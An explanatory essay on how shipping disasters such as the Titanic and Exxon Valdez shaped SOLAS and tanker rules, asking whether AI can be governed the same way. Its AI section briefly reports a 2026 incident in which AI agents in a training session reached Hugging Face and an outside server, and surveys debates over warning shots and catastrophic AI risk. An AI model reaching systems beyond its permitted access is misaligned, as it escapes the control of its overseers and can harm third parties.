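# Disasters as the driver of maritime and industrial safety rules, and whether AI can be governed the same way

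## What it means to say that disasters drive safety rules

Many safety rules for ships and industrial plants date from the years just after a catastrophe. States signed the first international treaty on safety at sea in 1914, two years after the Titanic sank, and the United States began requiring double hulls on oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. People in shipping often treat this pattern as a general law. In Marine Link's *Disasters at Sea & Their Impact on Shipping Regulation* (2014), Josh Smith, a professor at the US merchant marine academy at Kings Point, says that "changes in marine safety are almost exclusively disaster-driven". Robert Frump, a journalist who has written about unsafe American cargo ships, goes further in the same article, saying that changes come "only when there is a meaningful disaster".

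To say that disasters drive safety rules means that governments change the rules because ships sink and people die, and that foresight, research and good engineering seldom lead to change without a disaster. Whether the new rules make ships safer is a separate question.

The usual evidence that disasters drive safety rules is a list of accidents, each with the rule that followed. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow door open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. An international code followed that requires every shipping company to run an audited safety management system. After the ferry Estonia sank in 1994, killing 852 people, designers had to make ferries that could take up to half a metre of water on the car deck before starting to list. People who compile these lists start from accidents that changed something, so the lists don't show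 how many accidents changed nothing, or how many rules were introduced without an accident.

### Three versions of the claim

"Disasters drive safety rules" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a disaster is enough to produce a new rule, that a new rule requires a disaster, or only that a disaster determines when a rule is adopted.

Frump's own subject suggests that a serious disaster is not sufficient to produce a safety rule. In 1952 the Pendleton and the Mercer, two ageing ships from the Second World War, split in two off Cape Cod at almost the same time. The US Coast Guard kept passing ships of that generation through inspection, partly, Smith says, because strictness would have shut down much of the American merchant fleet. Frump puts the deaths from the condition of these ships at 500 or more. Serious action came only after the coal carrier Marine Electric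 broke up off Virginia in 1983, killing 31 of the 34 people aboard. Some 70 old ships were then scrapped. The earlier losses might not count as "meaningful" disasters in Frump's sense, but if a disaster is meaningful only when a rule follows it, the claim that meaningful disasters produce rules is merely true by definition.

Frump's "only when" means that no safety rule comes without a disaster. Read strictly, a single well-documented exception would refute it, while Smith's "almost exclusively" allows for a few exceptions. The claim that disasters are necessary is also harder to test in shipping than it looks, because there have been so many accidents that a determined historian could find an earlier one to match nearly any rule.

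The timing version is the most modest. In it, people have already drafted a rule or begun work on it, and a disaster determines when it takes effect. The tankers Erika (1999) and Prestige (2002) spilled oil in European waters after governments had scheduled the phase-out of single-hulled tankers. Simon Bennett of the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, told Marine Link that the two spills brought "a massive acceleration" of that schedule.

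Which of these versions is true matters a good deal for a field that has not yet had a disaster. If a rule cannot pass without one, campaigning for it beforehand is close to wasted effort. But if disasters only determine when rules pass, drafting a rule and persuading people to support it beforehand may be most of the work of getting it adopted.

### Terms

A few terms keep the arguments apart:

- A safety ratchet is a pattern in which each disaster tightens the rules and governments seldom loosen them afterwards. Fire rules for passenger ships, for example, grew stricter after the Morro Castle burned off New Jersey in 1934 and again after the Yarmouth Castle fire of 1965.
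- A focusing event is a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time; the political scientist Thomas Birkland built a theory around the idea. The wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967 did this for oil pollution.
- A policy window, an idea that comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, so that a rule can pass. When scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, a UN framework and substitutes for the damaging chemicals were already at hand, and a treaty followed in 1987.
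- A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger plain while leaving time to act on it. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released negligible radiation, and American regulators then had time to reform operator training and emergency planning.
- A pre-emptive rule is a binding limit that governments adopt before the harm it addresses has happened. States negotiated both the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty ahead of any major disaster in either place.

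The ozone, Three Mile Island and treaty examples come from *When have warning shots led to international…*, a post in the newsletter The Option Space that surveys historical crises for lessons about AI.

Of these terms, "warning shot" has the least settled meaning. The Option Space post uses it for anything that makes an extreme future risk vivid to the public and policymakers, including a scientific discovery and arguably the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Preparing for a warning shot*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits it to a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) that falls short of threatening human existence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes a limited disaster, or "Chernobyl moment". AI has already produced several warning shots under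 the broadest definition, but it is hard to name one under the narrowest.

People also disagree about what particular events show. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents in a training session had unexpectedly got into Hugging Face, an online repository of machine-learning tools. The company called this a warning shot to the world, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators uncritically accepted the industry's version of the story. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that critics blame many of the year's incidents on lapses in company security. Both sides accept that the agents got in, but they disagree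 about whether the episode points to a larger danger, and the record of the breach alone cannot settle that.

A law passed before a disaster can still be reactive if it does little until harm occurs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds this in the incident-reporting duties of the EU's AI Act and of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which in most cases begin only after someone has suffered harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is a reportable incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a government to report even a single case of smallpox.

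### How states make a rule for ships

Ships move between jurisdictions, so most of the important rules are treaties. States negotiate them at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which began work in 1958 and is now responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements. The best known is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating ships.

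A member state can raise the need for a new rule in one of IMO's committees, such as the Maritime Safety Committee. If the states agree on a text, they adopt it, but adoption alone does not bind any government. According to IMO's *Conventions*, each government must also consent formally, usually by ratifying the treaty after passing any legislation its constitution requires. The convention enters into force, and binds the governments that ratified it, once it meets the conditions in its text.

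Governments must then enforce the conventions, since IMO has no power to do so itself. The main responsibility lies with the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship. It applies the rules to its own fleet, sets the penalties and sees that each ship carries certificates showing that it meets the standard. A weakness of this arrangement is that a ship can harm a country other than its flag state. When the Argo Merchant spilled 7.6 million gallons of oil off Massachusetts in December 1976, the primary duty to keep the ship up to standard lay with Liberia, where it was registered, rather than with the United States.

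Port states fill part of the gap. A port state is any country whose harbour a foreign ship enters, and its officers may inspect the visitor. They begin with the certificates. If they find clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match its papers, or that the crew do not know essential procedures, they look more closely, and they can detain the ship until the owner puts the fault right. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. Nine regional agreements coordinate them, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system. (Port state control fits the claim about disasters rather well: Marine Link traces the European agreement, signed in 1982, to the wreck of the tanker Amoco Cadiz off Brittany four years earlier.)

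### Tacit acceptance

Most changes to ship safety rules are amendments to existing conventions, so how soon a new rule can become binding after an accident depends on the amendment procedure. Under the older conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had explicitly accepted it. A government that did nothing, whether because it opposed the amendment or because its parliament was busy, in effect voted no. The number of acceptances required was often higher than the number that had brought the convention into force, and it rose as more states joined.

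States intended to keep the 1960 version of SOLAS current through periodic amendments, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. They adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to IMO, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 the states wrote a new convention that included all of these amendments.

SOLAS 1974 also introduced tacit acceptance, a procedure by which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. For most of the technical annexes, governments count as having accepted an amendment two years after IMO sends it to them, unless more than one third of them object or the objectors' combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The Maritime Safety Committee may shorten the two years to as little as one.

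In a hypothetical convention with 150 parties, a two-thirds rule would require 100 governments to accept an amendment before it took effect. Under the SOLAS formula, the amendment would take effect unless 51 governments objected, or fewer if their combined fleets were large enough. Inaction, which used to delay amendments, now allows them to pass. IMO says that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

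The Yarmouth Castle burned in November 1965, and states adopted the first of the failed amendments the following year. The convention that incorporated those amendments came into force on 25 May 1980, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*. The amendments therefore did not bind flag states under the treaty until more than fourteen years after the fire, although individual countries were free to act sooner.

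Tacit acceptance only partly explains how rules follow disasters. It shortens the wait after states have agreed on an amendment, but it does nothing to make them agree. It also doesn't speed up an entirely new convention, which states must still ratify. States adopted MARPOL, the convention against pollution from ships, in 1973, and it took effect in 1983, sixteen years after the Torrey Canyon spill. The procedure takes the same time for an amendment that no accident prompted, so it would work equally well for pre-emptive rules if states chose to write them.

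### The question for AI

Learning from disasters requires surviving them. Some people think that humanity might not survive the first major AI failure.

The main positions differ over what to do about that possibility:

- One camp would let AI rules follow incidents, as they did at sea, an attitude that its opponents in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) label "wait and see".
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a halt to frontier AI development now, because they expect superintelligence to bring an irreversible failure, one after which nobody can repair the harm or try a better rule.
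- The AI researcher David Krueger holds, in *Warning Shots* (2026), that governments can act without a disaster once politicians see that their own lives are at stake.
- Others think smaller failures may well come first, and *Preparing for a warning shot* urges people to plan now for how to use them.
- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the bleaker view that a warning shot by itself would not slow a race between developers.
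- *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects the hope that a disaster will do the persuading, which its author likens to the old saying that regulation is "written in blood".

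## The Titanic and the first international convention on safety at sea

The Titanic struck an iceberg late in the evening of 14 April 1912 and sank in less than three hours, killing about 1,500 people. Twenty-one months later, thirteen countries signed the first version of SOLAS in London. The sinking is the best-known example of a disaster that produced a safety rule. It is also a good test of whether disasters drive such rules, because the British inquiry questioned the regulators as well as the crew, and published what the regulators had been doing about lifeboats in the years before.

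### The lifeboat table of 1894

In 1912 the number of lifeboats a British ship had to carry depended mainly on its tonnage. The Board of Trade, the government department that regulated merchant shipping, had set the requirements in a table issued in March 1894. The last row covered ships of "10,000 and upwards" tons, which had to carry 16 boats under davits (the small cranes that lower boats over the side), with a combined volume of at least 5,500 cubic feet. The Titanic, at 46,328 tons, therefore had the same minimum requirements as a ship of 10,000 tons. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, nobody saw a need to extend the table in 1894 because the largest emigrant steamer then afloat was the Lucania, of 12,952 tons.

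If an emigrant ship's boats under davits could not hold everyone aboard, its owners had to add boats or rafts until the total volume was three quarters greater than the table's minimum. For the Titanic, that meant another 4,125 cubic feet, or 9,625 in all. At 10 cubic feet per person, the law required places for 962 people.

The Titanic exceeded this. The British report's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* lists 14 lifeboats for 65 people each, two emergency boats for 40 each and four collapsible boats for 47 each, a total of 1,178 places.

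| | People |
|---|---|
| Places required under davits (5,500 cubic feet) | 550 |
| Places required with the emigrant-ship addition (9,625 cubic feet) | 962 |
| Places on the Titanic | 1,178 |
| People aboard on 14 April 1912 | 2,201 |
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

The boats could therefore hold just over half of the people on that voyage, and a third of those a full ship would carry. *American Inquiry and Titanic Investigation* (Smith, 1912), the report of the US Senate's inquiry, gives slightly different figures of 1,176 places and 2,223 people.

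Rule 12 could have lowered the Titanic's legal minimum even further, to 756 places, because it halved the extra boats required of any ship whose watertight compartments satisfied the Board. The owners never asked for this concession because they already had more boats than the law required.

### What officials knew before the sinking

Officials had noticed the shortage of boats a quarter of a century earlier. In 1886 three senior officers of the Board of Trade studied the ships that took emigrants across the Atlantic, and found that a ship leaving with 1,200 people was required to carry boats for only 216. They recommended doubling the boats and adding enough collapsibles and rafts for everyone, even though they noted the trade's "remarkable immunity from loss of life". A House of Commons committee reached much the same view in 1887. Parliament passed an act on life-saving appliances the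 next year, and the table of 1894 came out of the law that replaced it. Foresight therefore produced a rule, though a much weaker one than the officers or the committee had wanted.

The Board then did not change the table for eighteen years, while the largest ships more than tripled in size. Sir Alfred Chalmers, its nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why. He had found the Atlantic crossing to be the safest mode of travel in the world, and thought it wrong to regulate it "as long as the record was a clean one". He said ships were getting stronger, followed agreed routes that avoided ice and fog, and had wireless. He believed that 16 boats, with the supplementary ones, were as many as a crew could launch quickly, and that more boats would mean carrying extra men across the ocean with nothing to do. He also said that owners were already voluntarily exceeding the table's requirements.

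Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, saw some force in these reasons but held that they did not justify the delay. He answered the last one by arguing that if owners were voluntarily carrying more boats than the law required, the law required too few. In the House of Commons that October, a speaker called his verdict "a very grave censure" of the Board (Hansard, 1912). Chalmers's first reason amounts to a policy of waiting for an accident, and the clean record he relied on came mostly from smaller ships.

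The Board had begun to reconsider its lifeboat rules by the time Chalmers retired. A member of Parliament asked in November 1910 why the Olympic, the Titanic's sister ship, would have only 14 lifeboats, and a second question followed in February 1911. The Board asked its principal officers in Glasgow, London and Liverpool for proposals, and all three suggested a large increase. Its chief ship surveyor, a Mr Archer, went further, proposing a scale that would have given a ship of the Titanic's size 24,937 cubic feet of boats, enough for everyone who was aboard when it sank. But Archer also wanted to let ships that were well divided into watertight compartments carry fewer boats, and that reduction would have left room for only 1,750 people.

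The Board passed the question to a committee of advisers, who reported in July 1911. For the largest ships they proposed a total of 14,525 cubic feet of lifeboat space, or about 1,450 places. They also proposed to exempt ships with wireless and efficient watertight compartments from carrying the additional boats. The Titanic certainly had wireless and probably had efficient compartments, as the inquiry observed in *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, so under these proposals it could lawfully have sailed with 830 places, fewer than the 962 required by the old rules.

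Even this advice had no effect. A question about the proper depth of a lifeboat led to experiments, which caused delay, and the Board's reply to the committee is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the ship sank. (Mersey was satisfied that staff had begun preparing the letter some days earlier.) The Board asked for "a very careful and thorough revision" of the table and saw no reason why new ships could not have more davits.

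A revision was already under way, so the Titanic partly fits the modest version of the claim, that a disaster mainly affects when a rule arrives. But the sinking seems to have changed the content of the rule too. In 1911 the Board, its surveyor and its advisers were all considering whether to let ships with better compartments carry fewer boats. After the sinking, Archer told the inquiry that he had changed his mind and would now drop Rule 12. The Board's revision might still have ended in boats for everyone, but the proposal that had got furthest would have allowed the Titanic to carry fewer.

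Scientific American's *Titanic* reports that early designs called for 64 lifeboats and that the company had cut the number to 20 by the launch. Arguments for the cut included that a full set would make the ship top-heavy and that a crew would have no time to launch them. According to the magazine, the main reason was probably to keep the decks clear for wealthy passengers. The ship had the equipment for more boats, since the Senate inquiry found that its 16 sets of davits could have handled 48.

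### Boats for everyone, and crews able to launch them

Mersey signed his report on 30 July 1912. Three of its 24 *Recommendations* rejected the principle behind the old table. Under them, lifeboat places would depend on the number of people aboard instead of tonnage, good watertight compartments would not reduce the number of places required, and there would be places for everyone unless the Board of Trade found this impracticable in a special case. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations*, issued two months earlier, called for a place for every passenger and crew member and allowed no exceptions.

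More boats would have solved only part of the problem, because the crew had not filled the ones they had. By the British count, 712 people survived, about 652 of whom left the ship in boats, an average of 36 to a boat. Boat 1 left with 12 people in its 40 places, and Boats 6 and 7, with 65 places each, left with fewer than 30 people apiece. Many passengers thought the ship safer than a 65-foot drop to the water, some women would not leave their husbands, and officers feared that a full boat might buckle. The crew had held no proper boat drill, and some did not know which boat was theirs. The Senate inquiry's *Abandoning Ship* blames the half-empty boats for the needless loss of several hundred lives.

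Time was also short. The first boat reached the water more than an hour after the collision, and men were still struggling with the last two collapsibles when the ship sank. It is doubtful how many of an extra 20 or 30 boats the same crew could have launched after the same slow start.

Both inquiries therefore wanted drills. Mersey proposed one soon after leaving port and at least one a week during the voyage. The senators proposed two a month, with at least four trained crew members assigned to each boat. The 1914 convention adopted most of these proposals. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, it required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone aboard, boats strong enough to be lowered full, emergency duties for each member of the crew, and drills before and during every voyage.

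Shipowners acted before new rules required them to. On 20 April 1912, five days after the sinking, the group that owned the Titanic's operator announced that its ships would carry boats and rafts for everyone aboard, according to a chronology in GG Archives' *Anatomy of the RMS Titanic Disaster*. On its last voyage in 1915, the rival Cunard company's Lusitania carried 1,959 people and had 48 boats with 2,605 places. Eighteen of the boats were collapsibles that the crew had stowed underneath ordinary lifeboats, according to the Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Lifeboats and Life-Saving Appliances*, so the shortage of deck space was manageable.

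### The radio watch and the Californian

The cargo steamer Californian had stopped for the night in ice to the north of the Titanic. Its only wireless operator went to bed at 11.30 p.m., ten minutes before the collision, and missed the distress calls. The men on watch saw eight white rockets, tried to contact the other ship by signal lamp and told their captain, Stanley Lord, who was resting in the chart room. Nobody woke the operator until morning. Mersey judged that the two ships were no more than ten miles apart and concluded, in *Circumstances in Connection with the SS Californian*, that the Californian "might have saved many if not all" of those who died. Captain Lord told the United States Senate Inquiry that an operator on duty would have picked up the call.

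The senators recommended an operator on duty day and night, a direct line from the wireless room to the bridge and a backup source of power. They also urged prompt passage of a radio bill that the Senate had already approved. Congress then passed the Radio Act of 1912. According to Marine Link's *Titanic & the Launch of a Landmark Safety Agreement*, the Act required ships to stay in contact with nearby vessels and coastal stations, and to have round-the-clock radio and backup power. The convention followed in 1914. It required radio on ships carrying more than 50 people (Kallada, 2014, *100 years of solas*) and a continuous watch on the larger classes of ship. The radio had to have a range of at least 100 miles, according to *Safety at Sea* (1914), a report in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post from the day after the signing.

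Whether a radio watch on the Californian would have saved anyone is still in dispute. The wreck of the Titanic, found in 1985, lay some 13 miles from the position that the 1912 inquiry had accepted, and the British government later had the evidence re-examined. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *RMS "Titanic" Reappraisal of Evidence Relating to SS "Californian"* (1992) concludes that the ships were probably about 18 miles apart. At that distance the Californian would have arrived well after the sinking and could only have picked up the survivors, as the liner Carpathia did. The inspector who first studied the evidence for the reappraisal disagreed and put the distance at five to seven miles. The case for a continuous watch holds at either distance, because the Carpathia was 58 miles away and its operator heard the distress call mainly by chance.

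The reappraisal also points out that in 1912 a distress rocket could be any colour and ships fired rockets for other purposes too, so the officer on the Californian's bridge had no sure way of telling what he was looking at. States did not require distress rockets to be red until 1948, thirty-six years after the inquiry had taken evidence on this confusion.

### Ice and bulkheads

*Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering* (Mersey, 1912) attributed the collision to "excessive speed". The Senate inquiry found that at least three ice warnings had reached the captain that day and that he had not slowed down. Mersey wanted shipping companies to instruct their captains to slow down at night or change course when other ships reported ice ahead. An International Ice Patrol began work in 1913, before any treaty existed. The convention then provided for a patrol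 that would warn ships of icebergs, destroy drifting wrecks and recommend safe routes. The US Coast Guard still runs the patrol.

The hull was a harder problem. Fifteen bulkheads divided the Titanic into 16 compartments, and the ship could float with any two of the main ones flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Seven of the bulkheads amidships reached only E deck, which was not watertight, so as the bow sank, water ran along the deck and down into the compartments behind. None of this broke a rule, since the bulkheads were higher than the official standard required and the Board apparently had no power to supervise how a builder divided up a hull, according to the British report's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels*.

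The convention replaced the builder's judgment with a calculation, which Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914) set out for American shipbuilders. The calculation starts from a "margin line", drawn three inches below the deck that the bulkheads reach. For any point along the ship, the floodable length is the longest stretch of hull, centred on that point, that can fill with water before the ship sinks past the margin line. This length limits how long a compartment may be.

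The calculation also allows for what is already inside the ship, since cargo leaves less room for water than empty cabins do. Under the convention, water was assumed to fill up to 60 per cent of a cargo space, 80 per cent of a steamship's machinery space and 95 per cent of the passengers' and crew's quarters. Other things being equal, passenger spaces therefore needed bulkheads closer together.

The convention set its strictest requirements for the longest passenger ships, whereas the old lifeboat table's requirements had stopped increasing at 10,000 tons. But the bulkhead rules applied fully only to ships whose keels were laid after 1 July 1915. For older ships, governments only had to consider practicable and reasonable improvements. The convention as a whole applied mainly to powered ships carrying more than 12 passengers on international voyages, which left out most cargo ships.

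### Thirteen countries sign, and war intervenes

Before 1914 each maritime country mostly made its own safety rules. According to J. Cowley, a former surveyor general at the British transport department, in *The International Maritime Organisation and national administrations*, governments hesitated to burden their own shipbuilders and shipowners until public opinion forced them to act, and then legislated mainly in response to their own major accidents. International agreement was still possible, as many other countries accepted the rules for avoiding collisions that French and British officials wrote in 1863.

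The sinking of the Titanic added pressure for common rules from both sides of the Atlantic. Mersey's last recommendation was an international conference. The United States accepted the inspection certificates of countries with laws similar to its own, and the senators proposed to end this unless those countries soon revised their laws along the lines of the committee's report. Foreign ships would then have had to meet American rules in full to take passengers from an American port. A British or German line with most of its business in New York must have preferred a common standard.

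Delegates from the thirteen countries met in London in November 1913, with Mersey leading the British delegation. Six committees divided the work, and the delegates signed the convention on 20 January 1914. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that they had reached almost unanimous agreement on such a technical subject in two months. The American delegate Andrew Furuseth dissented, resigning and sending the president his own report. It appears in Monthly Catalog's *Messages from President of United States transmitting authenticated copy of international convention* alongside a memorial from the International Seamen's Union.

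War then broke out in Europe, and only five of the thirteen countries ratified the convention. Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden all did so in the last days of December 1914. Britain had passed a Merchant Shipping Act to support the convention earlier that year, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. But when Britain ratified it, the foreign secretary reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the fighting stopped.

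IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* states that the war prevented the convention from coming into force, and Cowley agrees. But the British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, gives 1 July 1915 as the date of entry into force. This may be the formal date for the few countries that had ratified the convention. Even if so, it did not bind the other eight, including the United States, Germany and France.

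### From 1929 to 1974

States wrote four more versions of SOLAS over the next sixty years. The table takes most of its dates and attendance figures from Cowley.

| Version | Countries at the conference | Adopted | In force | Main impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 13 | January 1914 | Never, on IMO's account | The Titanic |
| 1929 | 18 | May 1929 | 1933 | Work left over from 1914 |
| 1948 | 30 | June 1948 | November 1952 | The Morro Castle fire, in part |
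| 1960 | 55 | June 1960 | May 1965 | New equipment, wider scope |
| 1974 | 71 | November 1974 | May 1980 | Amendments that had failed to take effect |

The 1929 convention, like the first, covered radio, bulkheads, life-saving equipment, fire protection and navigation. It also addressed questions that the earlier delegates had left vague. The Spectator (1929) complained shortly before the conference that the 1914 text did not clearly distinguish passenger ships from cargo ships, at a time when many cargo liners carried passengers. Britain implemented the new convention through the *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932*.

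Part of the 1948 version grew out of a fire on the liner Morro Castle. The ship caught fire off New Jersey in September 1934 on its way from Havana to New York, and 137 of the 549 people aboard died. The officer in command kept the ship at full speed into the wind, which fanned the flames. The chief engineer left in a lifeboat with his men. Crews launched only half the boats, and those were about a quarter full. Erich Doll, a US Coast Guard commander, told Marine Link that the aftermath led to the 1948 convention, which required passenger ships to be divided into vertical zones by fire-resistant walls.

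That explains the fire rules better than the date, since the conference met fourteen years after the fire, with a world war in between. The 1929 convention had also already dealt with fire protection. The domestic response was quicker. Josh Smith, the Kings Point professor, traces the founding of his academy to the behaviour of the ship's officers, by way of an act of 1936.

No single wreck prompted the 1960 convention. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2023) places it and the 1974 version after a series of losses, including the ferry Princess Victoria in 1953 and the liner Andrea Doria in 1956. Those losses may well have added to the pressure. But the largest change in 1960 was to extend many passenger-ship rules to cargo ships, and IMO attributes one of the main additions, the liferaft, to engineering advances that made rafts good enough to replace some lifeboats. The 1974 convention arose largely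 because the amendments to the 1960 version, most of which dealt with fire, had failed.

### Ferries after 1974

Disasters still prompted many of the amendments that followed. After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in March 1987, Britain brought proposals on ferry safety to IMO, and states adopted two sets of amendments based on them in April and October 1988. The fire on the ferry Scandinavian Star in 1990 led regulators to focus on firefighting systems and the layout of ships. In 1995, the year after the Estonia sank, states required public address systems on ferries that carry vehicles and full passenger information on all passenger ships. The wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012 led to new rules on safety signs.

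States also made changes in the same period that were not prompted by a shipwreck. In November 1988 they adopted a worldwide radio distress system and a common schedule for ship surveys. In 1996 they rewrote the whole chapter on life-saving equipment because, according to IMO, the technology had advanced since 1983. Since 1974, SOLAS has grown through both sudden additions after passenger-ship disasters and steadier technical revision in between.

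Bringing the conventions into force took longer than negotiating them. States agreed on the 1914 convention within two years of the Titanic, but the first SOLAS convention to bind the main shipping nations took effect in 1933, twenty-one years after the sinking. The wait between adoption and entry into force grew from about four years for the 1929 convention to five and a half for the 1974 one, as the number of countries taking part rose from 18 to 71. During these waits, passengers depended on national laws and on what shipowners chose to do. The 1988 ferry amendments, which came under tacit acceptance, each took eighteen months to enter into force.

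## The Exxon Valdez and the double-hull rule for oil tankers

The Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989. The United States then passed its own law requiring double hulls on oil tankers, applied it to foreign tankers using its ports, and persuaded the other members of the IMO to write a similar rule into MARPOL. American officials had asked for something close to this rule in the 1970s, and other governments had turned them down twice. After the Titanic, by contrast, states negotiated a treaty and then waited for one another to ratify it.

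### Tanker rules before 1989

The Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly on 18 March 1967 with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. Oil came ashore in Cornwall and Brittany, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. A spill of that size had only recently become possible. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), an assessment of the American law, the largest tankers at the end of the Second World War carried about 25,000 deadweight tons (a measure of the weight a ship can carry). By the 1990s the largest carried more than 550,000.

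In the late 1960s the US Coast Guard began to press at IMO for common rules on tanker design, which led to MARPOL in 1973. The convention's main design rule dealt with pollution from ordinary voyages. A tanker that has delivered its cargo needs ballast, or extra weight, to stay stable on the way back. Older ships took on seawater in their empty cargo tanks, and when the crew pumped it out, oil residue went into the sea with it. MARPOL required large new tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which never hold oil.

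The United States also asked the 1973 conference to require double bottoms, a second layer of steel beneath the cargo tanks, but the other states did not agree. It asked again after a run of tanker accidents in American waters in the winter of 1976–77, including the loss of the Argo Merchant. In 1978 the states again declined, but agreed as a compromise that new tankers of more than 20,000 deadweight tons would have their segregated ballast tanks where a collision or grounding was likely to do most damage. Those tanks are empty when the ship is loaded, so less oil escapes if they are hit, as IMO's *Tanker safety* explains. But they covered only part of the hull, and elsewhere a single plate of steel still separated the oil from the sea.

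### The grounding on Bligh Reef

The Exxon Valdez was three years old in 1989, so it was presumably built to the 1978 standard. By then, tankers had carried oil from the port of Valdez through Prince William Sound more than 8,700 times in twelve years without a major accident. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission's *Details about the Accident* (1990), part of the state's inquiry, describes a "general complacency" that grew out of this success. The clean safety record of Atlantic shipping had similarly reassured the Board of Trade before 1912.

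The ship left the terminal at 9.12 p.m. on 23 March with 53 million gallons of crude oil. A harbour pilot guided it through the narrows and got off at 11.24. Ice from a nearby glacier had drifted into the outbound shipping lane, and the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, told the Coast Guard's traffic centre that he would probably cross into the inbound lane to avoid it. He then turned due south without reporting the change, and the ship passed through the inbound lane towards Bligh Reef.

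At about 11.52 Hazelwood left the bridge. He told the third mate, Gregory Cousins, to start turning back towards the lanes when the ship drew level with a navigation light on Busby Island. Cousins had about 0.9 mile of water between the ice and the reef. According to a timeline in *The Grounding of the Exxon Valdez*, a case study by the shipowners' insurer UK P&I Club, he took a bearing on the light at 11.55 and recalled ordering the turn about two minutes later. Data from the ship's course recorder did not support the sequence of orders he described. The ship turned too late and too gently, and it hit the reef a few minutes after midnight.

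The rocks tore open eight of the eleven cargo tanks. About 5.8 million gallons escaped in the first three and a quarter hours, and oil eventually reached more than 1,100 miles of coast, according to IncidentNews' *T/V Exxon Valdez*. The clean-up cost about $1.85 billion in 1989 alone. But the spill ranked only 34th in the world by volume over the previous 25 years. The Alaska commission attributes the public anger partly to Americans' attachment to the Alaskan wilderness, so the spill's location seems to have done more than its size to make it a focusing event.

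### What the investigators blamed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found five probable causes:

- Cousins failed to manoeuvre the ship properly because he was tired and overworked.
- Hazelwood failed to provide a proper navigation watch because he had been drinking.
- Exxon's shipping company failed to supply a fit captain and a rested, large enough crew.
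- The Coast Guard's traffic service was ineffective, with poor equipment, too few staff, and weak training and management.
- The area lacked an effective pilotage service.

Some of the evidence on fatigue is disputed. Exxon said Cousins had slept for nearly ten of the previous 24 hours, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter to the head of the Coast Guard, concluded that he could have slept for as little as five or six hours. The ship had a crew of 19 besides the captain. In the 1950s, a tanker carrying about an eighth as much cargo would have had a crew of 40 or more.

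The findings on the Coast Guard are as damaging as those on the captain. The ship held its southward course for nearly 18 minutes, and the watchman at the traffic centre could almost certainly have followed it by switching his radar to a longer range. If he had radioed to ask what the ship was doing, Cousins would probably have turned sooner. In 1981 the local commander had recommended a radar nearer the reef, to show ships where the ice was. In 1988 the Valdez office lost seven posts, and its supervisors took on other duties. The Coast Guard had also proposed to drop the requirement for a federally licensed pilot in the waters around Bligh Reef.

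In its letter, the NTSB made twelve new recommendations to the Coast Guard. They covered rest, crew numbers, officers' driving records, radar, ice reports, radio equipment and pilots, but not hull design. Double hulls would not prevent a tired officer from running a ship aground. The case for them was that some ships would always run aground, and that those with double hulls would spill less oil.

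### How a double hull works, and what it cannot prevent

In a single-hulled tanker, the outer plating is also the wall of the cargo tank. If a rock tears open the bottom, oil runs out until its pressure at the hole falls to that of the seawater outside. Crude oil is about nine tenths as dense as seawater, so the flow stops when the depth of the oil left in the tank is about 1.1 times the depth of the hole below the sea's surface.

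Oil 20 metres deep in a tank presses on the bottom as hard as 18 metres of seawater would. If the bottom is 16 metres below the sea surface and is pierced, oil flows out until 17.8 metres remain, a loss of about a ninth. If the ship is stuck and the tide drops by two metres, more oil escapes until about 15.6 metres remain. A tanker aground on a reef can therefore leak for hours without losing all its cargo.

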